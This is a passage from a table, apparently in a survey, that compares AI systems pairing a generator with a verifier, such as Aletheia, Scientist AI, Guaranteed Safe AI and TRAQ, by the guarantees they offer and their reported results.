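| Composite system (Hintsanen) | Language model | The model's own refusal, or a gate with a fixed threshold | None | 0–4% hallucination on 50 questions; the instruction alone did as well on two of three models |
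| Aletheia (Feng and colleagues) | Gemini as generator and reviser | Gemini as verifier | None | On FirstProof, 6 of 10 problems answered in each run, with 4 and 5 solutions accepted |
| Layered blueprint | Large language model | Source check, critics, rule checks and controller | Mechanical for the procedure; statistical for errors if the developer calibrates the gate | Nothing for the whole system |
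| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Explainer suggests hypotheses; Predictor gives probabilities | Guardrail against harm | Theoretical bound on the chance of training a dangerous Predictor; none for wrong answers | Nothing |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Any AI system | Verifier | Proof or probability bound, if the world model and specification are right | Nothing for a general assistant |
| Planning with checkers (Kambhampati and colleagues) | Language model | VAL | Mechanical, if the formal description is right | 82% of block puzzles solved |
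| Database assistant (Wu) | Language model helps to choose a question template | Template matching and the user's confirmation | Mechanical, if the templates and data are right and the user confirms the intended question | No accuracy or coverage figures |
| TRAQ (Li and colleagues) | Retriever and generator | Two conformal thresholds, which remove passages and answers | Statistical: the answer set contains a right answer at the chosen rate, for questions that meet its conditions | About 6 to 13 answers per set at a 90% target |
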